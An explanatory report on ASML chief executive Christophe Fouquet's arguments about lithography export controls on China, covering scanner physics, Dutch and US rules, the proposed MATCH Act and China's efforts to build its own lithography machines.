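# ASML chief executive Christophe Fouquet on lithography export controls and China

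## Who Fouquet is, how lithography limits AI chips, and the first export rules

Christophe Fouquet is the chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon wafers. ASML is the only commercial maker of the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and which chipmakers need to produce the most advanced AI chips. Fouquet accepts that export rules should protect the newest technology, but argues that ASML, which earns money from selling older machines to China, should remain free to do so.

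Fouquet argued on the programme *Future Proof* in late 2026 that shutting a country out of the global supply chain altogether only makes it redouble its own development, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). Selling it machines more than ten years behind the frontier, he said, preserves the gap and keeps some business going. Much of this argument depends on what a chipmaker can do with an older machine, which depends first on optics.

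### Career

Fouquet, a French national born in 1973, has a master's degree in physics from Grenoble. According to the Milken Institute's *Christophe Fouquet*, he worked for two American chip-equipment makers, as a product manager at Applied Materials from 1997 to 2001 and as director of marketing at KLA-Tencor from 2003 to 2008. He joined ASML in 2008, starting in the department for deep ultraviolet machines (DUV, the older technology), and later ran its applications business.

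Fouquet took over the EUV business from Frits van Hout in April 2018, when ASML (2018) said the industry widely accepted EUV as its next lithography platform. He ran the business until 2022, so he was in charge of it when the first export block stopped EUV sales to China. After two years as chief business officer, he succeeded Peter Wennink as chief executive on 24 April 2024. He also took on the role of the departing technology chief, Martin van den Brink, as van Gerven (2023) reported for the trade publication Bits&Chips.

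Wennink had openly criticised limits on trade, and Fouquet promised continuity. In late 2023 he told reporters, in remarks carried by AJOT, that nobody should expect him to be "turning the table". He said ASML had been giving governments a "message of caution" and would continue to do so.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, and a factory makes each one in much the same way. It first coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the lithography machine, or scanner, then works like a projector. Light picks up the pattern from a master copy, called the mask, and optics shrink the pattern and focus it onto the wafer. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. The factory develops the film, etches the pattern into the material underneath and starts on the next layer, which has to line up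 with the last.

How fine the pattern can be follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one evenly spaced line to the next, and the half-pitch is half of that. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. In air it cannot exceed 1, but immersion DUV machines reach 1.35 by printing through a film of water, which bends light more strongly than air does. A lower value of the last term, k1, means finer lines. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* calls k1 "a collection of everything else" that sharpens the image, such as control over the angle at which light strikes the mask.

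The k1 values below are plausible ones for a process near its limit, not measurements from a particular factory.

| Machine | k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch | Half-pitch if k1 were 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 | about 40 nm | about 36 nm |
| EUV | 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 | about 13 nm | about 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 0.33 × 13.5 nm / 0.55 | about 8 nm | about 6 nm |

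EUV optics collect a much narrower cone of light than immersion optics, but EUV can still print finer features because its wavelength is fourteen times shorter. High-NA EUV, the newest version, uses the same light with larger optics.

ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1. The mask's row of lines splits the light into several beams that leave at fixed angles, and the closer the lines, the wider the angles. One beam alone would light the wafer evenly and print nothing, so the lens must pass at least two beams, which interfere to make stripes. (SemiWiki, a website for chip engineers, also works out resolution by counting the beams that get through the lens.) On the scale used for numerical aperture, neighbouring beams are wavelength/pitch apart and the lens is 2 × numerical aperture wide, so two beams fit only if the pitch is at least wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture). The half-pitch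 is therefore at least 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture, and the 0.25 is k1. Better film or software can bring a factory closer to this limit, but no single exposure of evenly spaced lines can go below it.

### Multiple patterning and its price

The limit applies to how closely lines can sit, not to how thin one line can be, so chipmakers can build a dense pattern in stages. One method is to print every second line, etch, and then print the lines in between with another mask. Another method needs only one exposure for the dense lines. The factory deposits a thin coating on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two thin walls in its place. Starting from the 40 nm half-pitch of an immersion machine, one round of doubling gives 20 nm and another gives 10 nm. In theory, 10 nm is finer than a single EUV exposure in the table.

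Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, has made "7-nanometre" chips this way. (The figure names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures any part of the chip.) One of them, made with an ASML machine, was the processor in a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023. So DUV has no sharp cutoff at a particular line width. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as inefficient, hard to scale and prone to defects, and as less and less competitive for the most critical layers from the 5-nanometre generation on. Makers of the best AI chips use that generation and later ones.

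Multiple patterning takes more time. A layer split over four masks goes through the scanner four times, with etching and cleaning after each pass, so the same scanners produce fewer wafers. It also makes alignment harder, because when a second set of lines has to fall exactly between the first, an error of a few nanometres can join two wires or leave a gap too narrow to work. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay", and a scanner with poor overlay is badly suited to multiple patterning even if its image is sharp.

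Multiple patterning also lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a hypothetical case, it adds 30 steps to making a chip, and each step independently leaves 99% of the chips working. After all 30 steps, 0.99^30, or about 74%, still work, so the factory must start roughly a third more wafers to deliver the same number of chips. Small changes in the quality of each step have a large effect. At 99.9% per step, about 97% of the chips survive, but at 98% only about 55% do. Large chips have lower yields than small ones because each has more area where a defect can land, and AI accelerators are among the largest chips made.

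A determined chipmaker can therefore use an older scanner to produce some advanced chips, but at a high cost per chip. That may be good enough for a phone maker with state backing. The lost output matters more for training large AI models, which takes very large numbers of chips.

### One supplier as a lever

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling access to the chips AI runs on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats the usual case for it: large training runs need power and buildings that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and computing operations can be counted. Data and algorithms are harder to control because people can copy them.

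Lithography adds a point of control much further up the supply chain. A handful of companies make advanced chips, and all of them need EUV scanners from ASML. A government that wants to keep advanced chipmaking out of a country can refuse export licences for a few hundred very large machines instead of tracking millions of chips small enough to carry in a suitcase. The effect also lasts, because each scanner withheld from a factory could have printed chips for years. Copying the machine is slow, partly because ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, as Manzoni (2025) noted in an interview with Fouquet for the business school IMD. Gilli and colleagues argue that even capturing an EUV machine would not provide the experience, supplier ties and maintenance skills needed to build and run others at a competitive level.

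Withholding new scanners does not affect the ones already in a factory, or chips that a buyer has already imported. Export rules also don't provide the means to monitor or control what happens after a sale. As Ansari points out, they depend on someone being able to check who uses the goods and for what, spot diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power through the cloud.

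In 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. ASML denied it, and the US government has published no evidence. ASML responded with a list of 314 working EUV machines and 26 retired ones, giving each machine's serial number, customer and location, according to 凤凰网's *担心EUV光刻机流到中国！荷兰将中国半导体列为极高风险* (2026). The list showed none in mainland China. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant maintenance. Fouquet later said that ASML knows where every machine is and how it is running.

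That is a strong reply about where the machines are, though it comes from the company under suspicion. It doesn't show where the chips go. A scanner in Taiwan may print a processor that a trader resells twice before it reaches a data centre, and ASML can't see those sales.

Lithography export controls also work only while there is one supplier. Ansari argues more generally that export controls become less effective if advanced manufacturing spreads. Fouquet opposes wider rules out of the same worry, since he expects them to speed up the development of Chinese machines.

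### The rules up to April 2024

The restrictions on ASML covered its most advanced machines first and later extended to less advanced ones. US pressure started in 2019, AJOT reported, when Donald Trump's administration pushed the Dutch government to ban sales of EUV machines to China. Some accounts put the start a year earlier. *ASML to undergo export restrictions in September*, a forum post by Chen that quotes press coverage, dates the Dutch restrictions on EUV exports to 2018. The earlier date may refer to a licence requirement, and the later one to the campaign to have the Dutch refuse the licence. According to ASML's list, no EUV machine has ever ended up in mainland China.

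In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. American rules bind American companies directly, but ASML, which makes the best DUV scanners, builds them in the Netherlands. To restrict their export to China, the US government needed either Dutch cooperation or a claim of jurisdiction over foreign goods. By late October 2023 it had used both.

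The Dutch rule came first. The government announced it in March 2023, published it on 30 June and brought it into force on 1 September. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave national security as the reason in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The government called the measure country-neutral, and the legal text does not mention China. Its explanatory note refers to advanced weapons, including "weapons of mass destruction" (translation by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2023), and adds that uncontrolled exports could harm Dutch and allied security in other ways over the long term.

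The order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), requires a licence from the minister to export certain chipmaking equipment. It sets technical thresholds for scanners and names no models. A scanner needs a licence if its light has a wavelength below 193 nm, which includes EUV. A scanner with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer needs a licence if it can resolve features of 45 nm or less and has an overlay of 1.50 nm or less.

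The order sets k1 at 0.25 for calculating resolution, so a scanner using 193 nm light needs a numerical aperture of at least 0.25 × 193 / 45, or about 1.07, to reach a resolution of 45 nm. No machine that prints through air can reach that aperture, so among 193 nm scanners only immersion machines meet the resolution test. The overlay test then separates newer immersion machines from older ones by the quality that matters most for multiple patterning. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), the rule covered the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and all later immersion models. ASML's other DUV machines needed no Dutch licence.

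Before the machine leaves, the exporter has to name the recipient, the final destination and the end user, and customs may ask for the sales contract and a statement of intended use. The minister can later withdraw a licence if the information was false, if the exporter breaks its conditions, or if foreign and security policy requires it. The government expected 24 applications at the start and then about 20 a year.

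The new rule had little effect at first because ASML obtained licences to keep shipping the affected machines to China until the end of 2023. The company told TMTPost (*ASML*, 2023) that it expected to receive practically no such licences from January 2024.

The United States then acted on its own. Rules published on 17 October 2023 extended US control to specified foreign-made machines containing any American material, and the Dutch government said little in public. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the rules restricted some mid-range immersion machines, and only for a limited number of advanced factories. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) later identified the models as the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Both fall just below the Dutch threshold. Because the American rule depended on the customer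 as well as the machine, the same scanner could be legal to sell to only some Chinese factories.

On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for shipments of two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The company said the decision affected a small number of customers in China.

When Fouquet took over that April, ASML could still sell the NXT:1980i to Chinese factories outside the advanced group, and it needed no Dutch licence for DUV machines that print without water. The MATCH Act, a US bill of 2026, would press allies to stop supplying the immersion machines still on sale to China.

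## Rule changes since 2024 and his claim that their motive is economic

On 4 September 2024, less than five months after becoming ASML's chief executive, Fouquet told an investor conference that US efforts to limit chip-related exports to China had become more "economically motivated" over time. He said it was "getting harder and harder" to argue that they served national security, according to van Gerven's *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as "economically motivated"* (2024). He hoped that resistance from US allies would eventually lead to an "equilibrium" and give the industry some stability.

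He had begun to make this case in July, when he told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the world needs the older-generation chips that Chinese factories make. Carmakers use them in large numbers. A rule that mainly affects such chips is harder to defend as a measure against Chinese weapons or AI.

### Three rules between September 2024 and April 2025

Two days after the conference, the Dutch government announced that it would take over licensing for two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from 7 September. Until then, ASML had needed an American licence to ship them to certain advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch requirement applied regardless of the buyer, so it also covered Chinese factories outside that group. The government could still grant licences, and ASML called the rule a technical change that would harmonise licensing and not affect its financial outlook.

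The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, said technological advances had made exports of this equipment riskier. Her statement counts against Fouquet's remark, since ASML's home government was now giving the reason he had just called hard to defend. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States already controlled these machines and the Dutch government may have wanted to bring decisions about a Dutch company back under Dutch law.

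In October Fouquet predicted that US pressure for more restrictions would continue. On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted another 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator, and added 140 organisations to its Entity List of foreign buyers that need a licence for American goods. The department also claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment, but exempted exports from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan.

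Because of that exemption, the effect on ASML depended largely on the Dutch government. ASML said it could lose some immersion sales if Dutch officials assessed the newly listed factories the same way American officials had. It kept its 2025 sales forecast.

The Dutch government followed in January 2025 by extending its export controls to more measuring and inspection equipment, effective 1 April. Some of these tools check whether each layer of a chip lines up with the one below, which makes them important for multiple patterning. ASML sells measuring equipment as well as scanners, but it expected no financial effect beyond what it had already told investors.

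By then Fouquet's complaint had shifted from Washington's reasons to who should make the rules. In March 2025 he said Europe should decide for itself. In May 2026 he called for more consistent rules, a reasonable request from a company that plans factories and orders parts years ahead. But consistent rules could also be stricter, and a bill already before Congress would make allied rules consistent by tightening them.

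### What the MATCH Act would do

The bill has House and Senate versions. Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 13 April with the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer and the Republican Jim Risch.

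Both set a timetable that starts on the day the bill becomes law. The Commerce and State departments would immediately begin asking allies that make chipmaking equipment to match American restrictions. Within 60 days they would give Congress a list of the equipment and factories concerned. By day 150, Commerce would have to tighten the rules for American-made equipment, and the two departments would have to report whether the allies had done the same. If an ally had not, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's exports.

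The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the secretaries of defence and energy agreed and the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. The Netherlands would therefore have at most 240 days.

The bill applies to machines built in the Netherlands because of their American contents. It covers foreign-made goods with any American content, and goods containing chips presumably designed or made with American technology. ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego, so it would find it very hard to build a scanner outside that definition. Commerce could also restrict the use of essential components without restricting the machine itself.

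The bill would ban sales of certain machines and sales to certain customers. The machine ban would stop sales of listed equipment to anywhere in China, and the list must include every immersion DUV scanner. The U.S. House of Representatives version adds "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". That wording would rule out the distinction made in the 2023 Dutch rule, which used overlay to separate newer immersion machines from older ones. Existing factories in China that belong to companies based elsewhere could still import the machines.

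The customer ban covers a wider range of equipment. It applies to almost any equipment that American rules can reach, including scanners that print without water, if the buyer is on the list of restricted factories. According to the Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, that list includes all factories run by SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. ASML could not sell SMIC even a basic DUV machine, but it could still sell one to a Chinese chipmaker with no ties to the restricted companies, unless officials added that machine to the equipment list.

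The bill would go furthest beyond existing practice on servicing. Both versions define servicing broadly enough to include training and remote troubleshooting. The scanners already in Chinese factories need calibration, spare parts and software updates. Van Gerven reported that Washington was already pressing for limits on this work in 2024, when Dick Schoof, then Dutch prime minister, said he would weigh ASML's interests against the American demand.

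| | House version, as introduced | Senate version, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing at restricted factories if an ally misses the deadline | Licence needed for all equipment within American reach, with refusal as the policy | The same, but only for equipment that the ally's own law also reaches, and only at factories in China or another country of concern |
| Immersion DUV scanners | All, whatever their overlay | All |
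| Expiry | After five years | None |
| View of diplomacy | Work closely with allies | Same, and a negotiated agreement is "the best and most sustainable path" |

The difference on servicing may matter little for immersion scanners. Both versions include servicing in the country-wide ban on listed equipment, so ASML's engineers would lose access to immersion machines at Chinese-owned factories. The narrower Senate wording matters more for older equipment. Oddly, the exception for foreign-owned factories in both texts mentions exports but not servicing.

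The House text has since changed. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted a substitute from Baumgartner and voted 36 to 8 to send the bill to the full House, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that an amendment dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in chips at very low temperatures, but kept the main proposals.

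### Opposition and status in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that its backers in Congress are trying to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, and want a final vote before the holiday recess. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

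Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) reported that Congress might adopt the measure this month. The Dutch news agency ANP was more definite in Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), giving the bill almost no chance of failing while it remains tied to the defence budget. That is plausible, because Congress has passed a defence act every year for decades. But negotiators can drop a provision before the final vote, and the Dutch government is trying to get this one dropped.

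Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice over the bill by late June. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, sounded irritated after the second round of talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill infringed Dutch sovereignty and damaged national interests. Four days later the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026).

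On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. That may not be enough, because a senior European official quoted by 葉 said the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative. Members of the Dutch parliament have written to US lawmakers, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported. Jetten has since announced his own appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

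A Dutch minister could accept every American security concern and still object that the Netherlands, as a sovereign country, should decide what it exports. Jetten adds that existing agreements already address those concerns. Supporters of the bill can reply that 150 days gives The Hague time to write its own rules, but it would have little say over their content because the United States would step in unless they had the same practical effect.

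ASML opposes the bill too. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that lost sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster, Stanciuc reported. The company also has a financial reason to object, because up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

### The accusation about an EUV machine

Lutnick's suspicion about an EUV machine, which Bloomberg reported in June 2026, added distrust of ASML to the argument over rules. Officials speaking anonymously went further than Lutnick, saying they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith and pointing to exports of EUV-related equipment. According to Gore-Langton, they declined to provide evidence because the information was sensitive.

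ASML denied both allegations, saying it had never shipped to China an EUV machine or any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one. It later gave a detailed list of machines and their locations, but the list covers only whole machines and cannot settle the allegation about parts. The phrase "specially designed" also leaves out general-purpose parts that fit both EUV and other equipment, so the two sides may partly have been talking about different goods.

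No public evidence supports either accusation. Gore-Langton notes that US officials had voiced similar suspicions before without proof, and that it was unclear what the administration wanted this time. Chinese interest in ASML's technology is well documented. In 2018, for example, a US court found that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen company secrets. This gives Washington a reason to worry about leaks, but it is not evidence that ASML shipped anything.

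### Testing the claim about motive

Fouquet is right that the motives are partly economic, because the MATCH Act's sponsors say so. Both versions of the bill call for "a level global playing field", and the Senate sponsors put the idea in the title of their announcement, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim Ricketts Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. American toolmakers face stricter limits on sales to China than some foreign competitors, and the sponsors want the same limits for all toolmakers.

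They also give security reasons. The bill's opening findings describe AI as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power" and link Huawei, SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers to Military-Civil Fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, makes the technical argument that Chinese companies have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used multiple patterning to make advanced chips with them.

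Ricketts's reasoning is harder to classify as either economic or security-related. According to 葉, he says keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to stop it from developing a domestic chip industry. Such an industry would supply the Chinese military and AI companies, and would also compete with American firms for ordinary customers.

Some features of the bill are hard to explain by commercial motives alone. Congress could put American and foreign companies on equal terms by letting American companies sell more to China, but the sponsors chose to restrict foreign companies instead. The United States also has no maker of immersion scanners that could take over ASML's Chinese orders. The only other supplier outside China is Nikon, a Japanese company that the ban would also cover. A Chinese factory that can't buy scanners will probably also buy fewer American etching and deposition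 tools, since it needs all of them to make a chip.

Other features fit Fouquet's account better. The sponsors intend the ban on immersion machines to cover "advanced and legacy chips", according to Rep. Baumgartner's office, and legacy chips include the simple ones in cars that Fouquet was defending in 2024. The sponsors can justify this because the same immersion scanner can print either kind and a factory can change what it makes. The amendment on cryogenic etching is harder for them to justify, because it relaxed the treatment of a tool that the American company Lam Research sells, while the bill kept its ban on scanners that no American company makes. But the change also helps Tokyo Electron of Japan, so it is only weak evidence of favouritism.

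The strongest evidence for Fouquet's claim is the Trump administration's agreement in August 2025 to license sales of certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The payment did nothing to reduce any security risk the chips posed. But the deal was the president's, and it is weak evidence of what Ricketts or Kim want. Several members of Congress have pushed for tighter controls than the White House has.

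His other statement, that the security case was getting harder to make, has held up less well. A year before he said it, SMIC's processor for the Huawei phone had shown what a company that the US government considers a military risk could make with an immersion scanner. An economic motive for the rules would not make the scanner any less useful to such a company. ASML would lose sales under either motive, so its chief executive has an incentive to emphasise the economic one, which makes the rules look less legitimate.

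How governments apply the rules would be better evidence. If officials mainly refuse licences for factories that can make advanced chips, and approve them for factories that demonstrably can't, security is the better explanation. If refusals instead follow the interests of American suppliers, or disappear when Beijing makes a trade concession, Fouquet's explanation becomes more likely. Licence decisions are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't easily check this.

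Congress could also ask whether the existing controls have worked. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 for a bill requiring the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on the impact and effectiveness of US chip controls on China, but it approved the MATCH Act the same day, without waiting for the report.

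## His argument that a wider ban would speed up China's own machines

Fouquet argues that stricter export controls would backfire by speeding up China's development of its own lithography machines. In May 2026 he compared that effort to growing food in a desert, asking Toby Sterling of Reuters how long it would take someone there with no more access to food to make a garden. "It's a matter of survival," he said.

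He made the same case to the Financial Times in September, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大*, 2026). He accepted that governments may restrict some technologies for obvious and legitimate reasons. But he said excessive limits take away hope, and people without hope develop their own technology faster and may eventually become strong competitors.

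In November he described his preferred policy to Semafor as a "generation gap", under which China could keep buying older machines but not the newest ones. He supports the EUV ban. He told Sterling that the DUV machines ASML sells to China are based on technology from 2015, eight chip generations ago.

Fouquet's argument against a wider ban works only if China's effort to build its own machines depends on how much access to foreign ones it expects. The older machines must also add little to China's AI capability, since otherwise selling them would narrow the gap. His warning about competitors assumes that Chinese machines would eventually be sold abroad, where Western governments could not control them.

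### Did the controls speed up China's programmes?

China was trying to build its own scanners long before the United States moved to stop it from buying ASML's. Most of the dates below come from AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) and Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), an investigation into a secret EUV project in Shenzhen.

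| Year | Chinese lithography | Foreign restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The state-backed company SMEE starts work on a DUV scanner | |
| 2008 | The state funds a second attempt | |
| 2015 | The "Made in China 2025" plan makes EUV a national goal | |
| 2018–19 | China starts recruiting chip experts from abroad with large bonuses | Washington presses the Dutch to block EUV sales and blacklists Huawei |
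| 2020–21 | Huawei takes a central role in chipmaking equipment | Huawei loses access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC |
| 2022–23 | Two new scanner companies, Yuliangsheng and Aishengna, start up | The US restricts chipmaking equipment and the Dutch restrict newer immersion scanners |
| 2025 | An EUV prototype produces light, and SMIC tests a Chinese immersion scanner | |
| 2026 | Aishengna begins producing immersion scanners | Congress considers the MATCH Act |

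The first three rows count against Fouquet's argument. China already wanted its own machines when it could still buy foreign ones, and one person close to the Shenzhen project told Reuters that Beijing wants the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains". A government with that aim would continue developing its own machines even if ASML kept selling it older scanners.

The later rows support his argument. SMEE achieved little in its first two decades. It built a prototype DUV scanner in 2011 but never sold it commercially. After 2019 China had more money and better engineers working on the problem, and it got results within about six years. But Huawei changed course after losing its chip supply, which is a different restriction from a ban on scanners. The AI boom has also made advanced chips more valuable to China, and would have done so under any export rules.

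Bans also give Chinese toolmakers customers, which is a more concrete reason than lost hope to think that bans help them. A scanner improves when a busy factory runs it and reports what goes wrong. Chinese factories have avoided domestic scanners while they could buy ASML's, because ASML's machines print more wafers and ruin fewer. According to the AI Futures Project, a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had "ever dared to activate such a machine". Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, that US controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography".

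Other kinds of chipmaking equipment offer a precedent. The memory maker YMTC got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before US restrictions hit it in 2022. It is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Scanners are harder to replace than etching or deposition tools, so the same shift in lithography would probably take longer.

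A wider ban would add less to this effect than the controls as a whole have done. SMIC's most advanced factories already have a reason to try Chinese scanners, and Aishengna started production before Congress had passed anything. The MATCH Act would push ordinary Chinese chipmakers towards Aishengna as well, bringing it more orders and experience. That is a real drawback of the bill, but some of it may already be unavoidable, since van der Lugt says Chinese firms no longer really believe they can rely on Dutch technology.

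In September 2024 Fouquet also told investors that existing restrictions were slowing Chinese advances in chipmaking, Sterling (2024) reported in *ASML CEO*. Reuters' sources on the Shenzhen project agreed that restrictions had held back Chinese self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. Controls can slow chipmaking and still speed up the development of Chinese machines, because a factory loses output as soon as it can't get a scanner, while a domestic replacement takes years to develop. The value of the delay depends on how much the next few years matter, so someone who expects them to decide who leads in AI could accept Fouquet's account of Chinese behaviour and still support the ban.

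### What older machines add to China's AI capability

The technology's age is a poor guide to what it can make. The NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine that ASML introduced in 2015 and China has imported in large numbers, can make 7-nanometre chips through multiple patterning. TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production with immersion machines in 2018. Fouquet is right that the industry has moved on, since TSMC now makes 2-nanometre chips, but 7-nanometre chips are still useful for AI.

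Semafor raised this objection with him, citing Huawei's AI chips, which are made without EUV. Fouquet answered that this method takes extra steps and gives poor yields. The available figures support him. A 7-nanometre process without EUV needs about 19 multiple-patterning masks for the chip's lower layers, compared with about 10 for a similar process with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's defect density at about 0.14 (per square centimetre, the usual unit), roughly double that of two advanced TSMC processes.

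A simple model shows what this means for large chips. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a chip, then:

yield = e^(−chip area × defect density)

For a phone processor of 1 square centimetre, yield is about 87% at SMIC's defect density and 93% at half that density. For a hypothetical AI chip of 6 square centimetres, the figures are about 43% and 66%, so SMIC would need about one and a half times as many wafers to make the same number of good AI chips. Because it would also need nearly twice as many masks, each good chip would take close to three times as many exposures of those layers. Real AI chips have somewhat higher yields, because designers include spare circuits and can switch off faulty ones.

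A state-backed chipmaker can tolerate a threefold penalty if its customers can't buy anything better, but it needs more scanners to do so. The AI Futures Project notes that China can currently expand its 7-nanometre output only with imported scanners. An extra immersion machine therefore helps China considerably, though less than an EUV machine would.

Fouquet can reply that existing rules already keep immersion scanners from the most advanced Chinese factories, but less advanced factories can upgrade. TrendForce reports that Huali, part of the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, is preparing a 7-nanometre process in Shanghai. That would make it the second Chinese company, after SMIC, to offer one. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, in which the US House Select Committee on the CCP argues for tighter rules, says Chinese companies are "aggressively acquiring" advanced DUV machines that the rules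 bar only particular firms from buying.

Immersion scanners matter for making memory as well as Huawei's processors, and AI accelerators need large amounts of memory. CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM, the main working memory of computers. It has no EUV machines and prints its densest layers with immersion scanners and multiple patterning. Tom's Hardware expects it to be processing about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 40,000 in 2020 and close to the American company Micron. Most of that memory goes into ordinary devices.

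Fouquet's claims here are also in tension. His comparison of older scanners to food in the desert implies that they are valuable to China, but if they add as little as he says, losing them should not make China desperate. He could reply that China needs them to make chips for cars and appliances but gains little from them in AI. That would be a good answer if the two uses required different machines.

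### What the 10-to-15-year estimate counts

In July 2024 Fouquet told Handelsblatt that China would struggle to recreate EUV machines. Fortune (2024) ran the story under a headline that put China a decade behind in chip technology. Later in 2024 and in 2025, he estimated the lag at 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project calls such public statements useful but says they lack specificity, and the gap does vary greatly depending on what is compared.

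| Milestone | Outside China | In China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial 7-nanometre chips | 2018 (TSMC) | 2023 (SMIC, in a Huawei phone) | 5 years |
| Immersion scanner at a chipmaker | 2004 (ASML) | 2025 (Yuliangsheng, in testing) | 21 years |
| Working EUV prototype | 2001 (ASML) | 2025 (Shenzhen project) | 24 years |
| Commercial 5-nanometre chips made with EUV | 2020 (TSMC) | 2037–2044 (AI Futures Project's forecast) | 17–24 years |

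None of these gaps matches Fouquet's figure of 10 to 15 years. The lag is much shorter in chips than in machines because SMIC makes its chips on ASML's scanners. His figure makes more sense as the time China still needs before it can make advanced chips on its own EUV machines. Counting forward from 2024 or 2025 gives a date between 2034 and 2040, which overlaps with the forecast in the last row.

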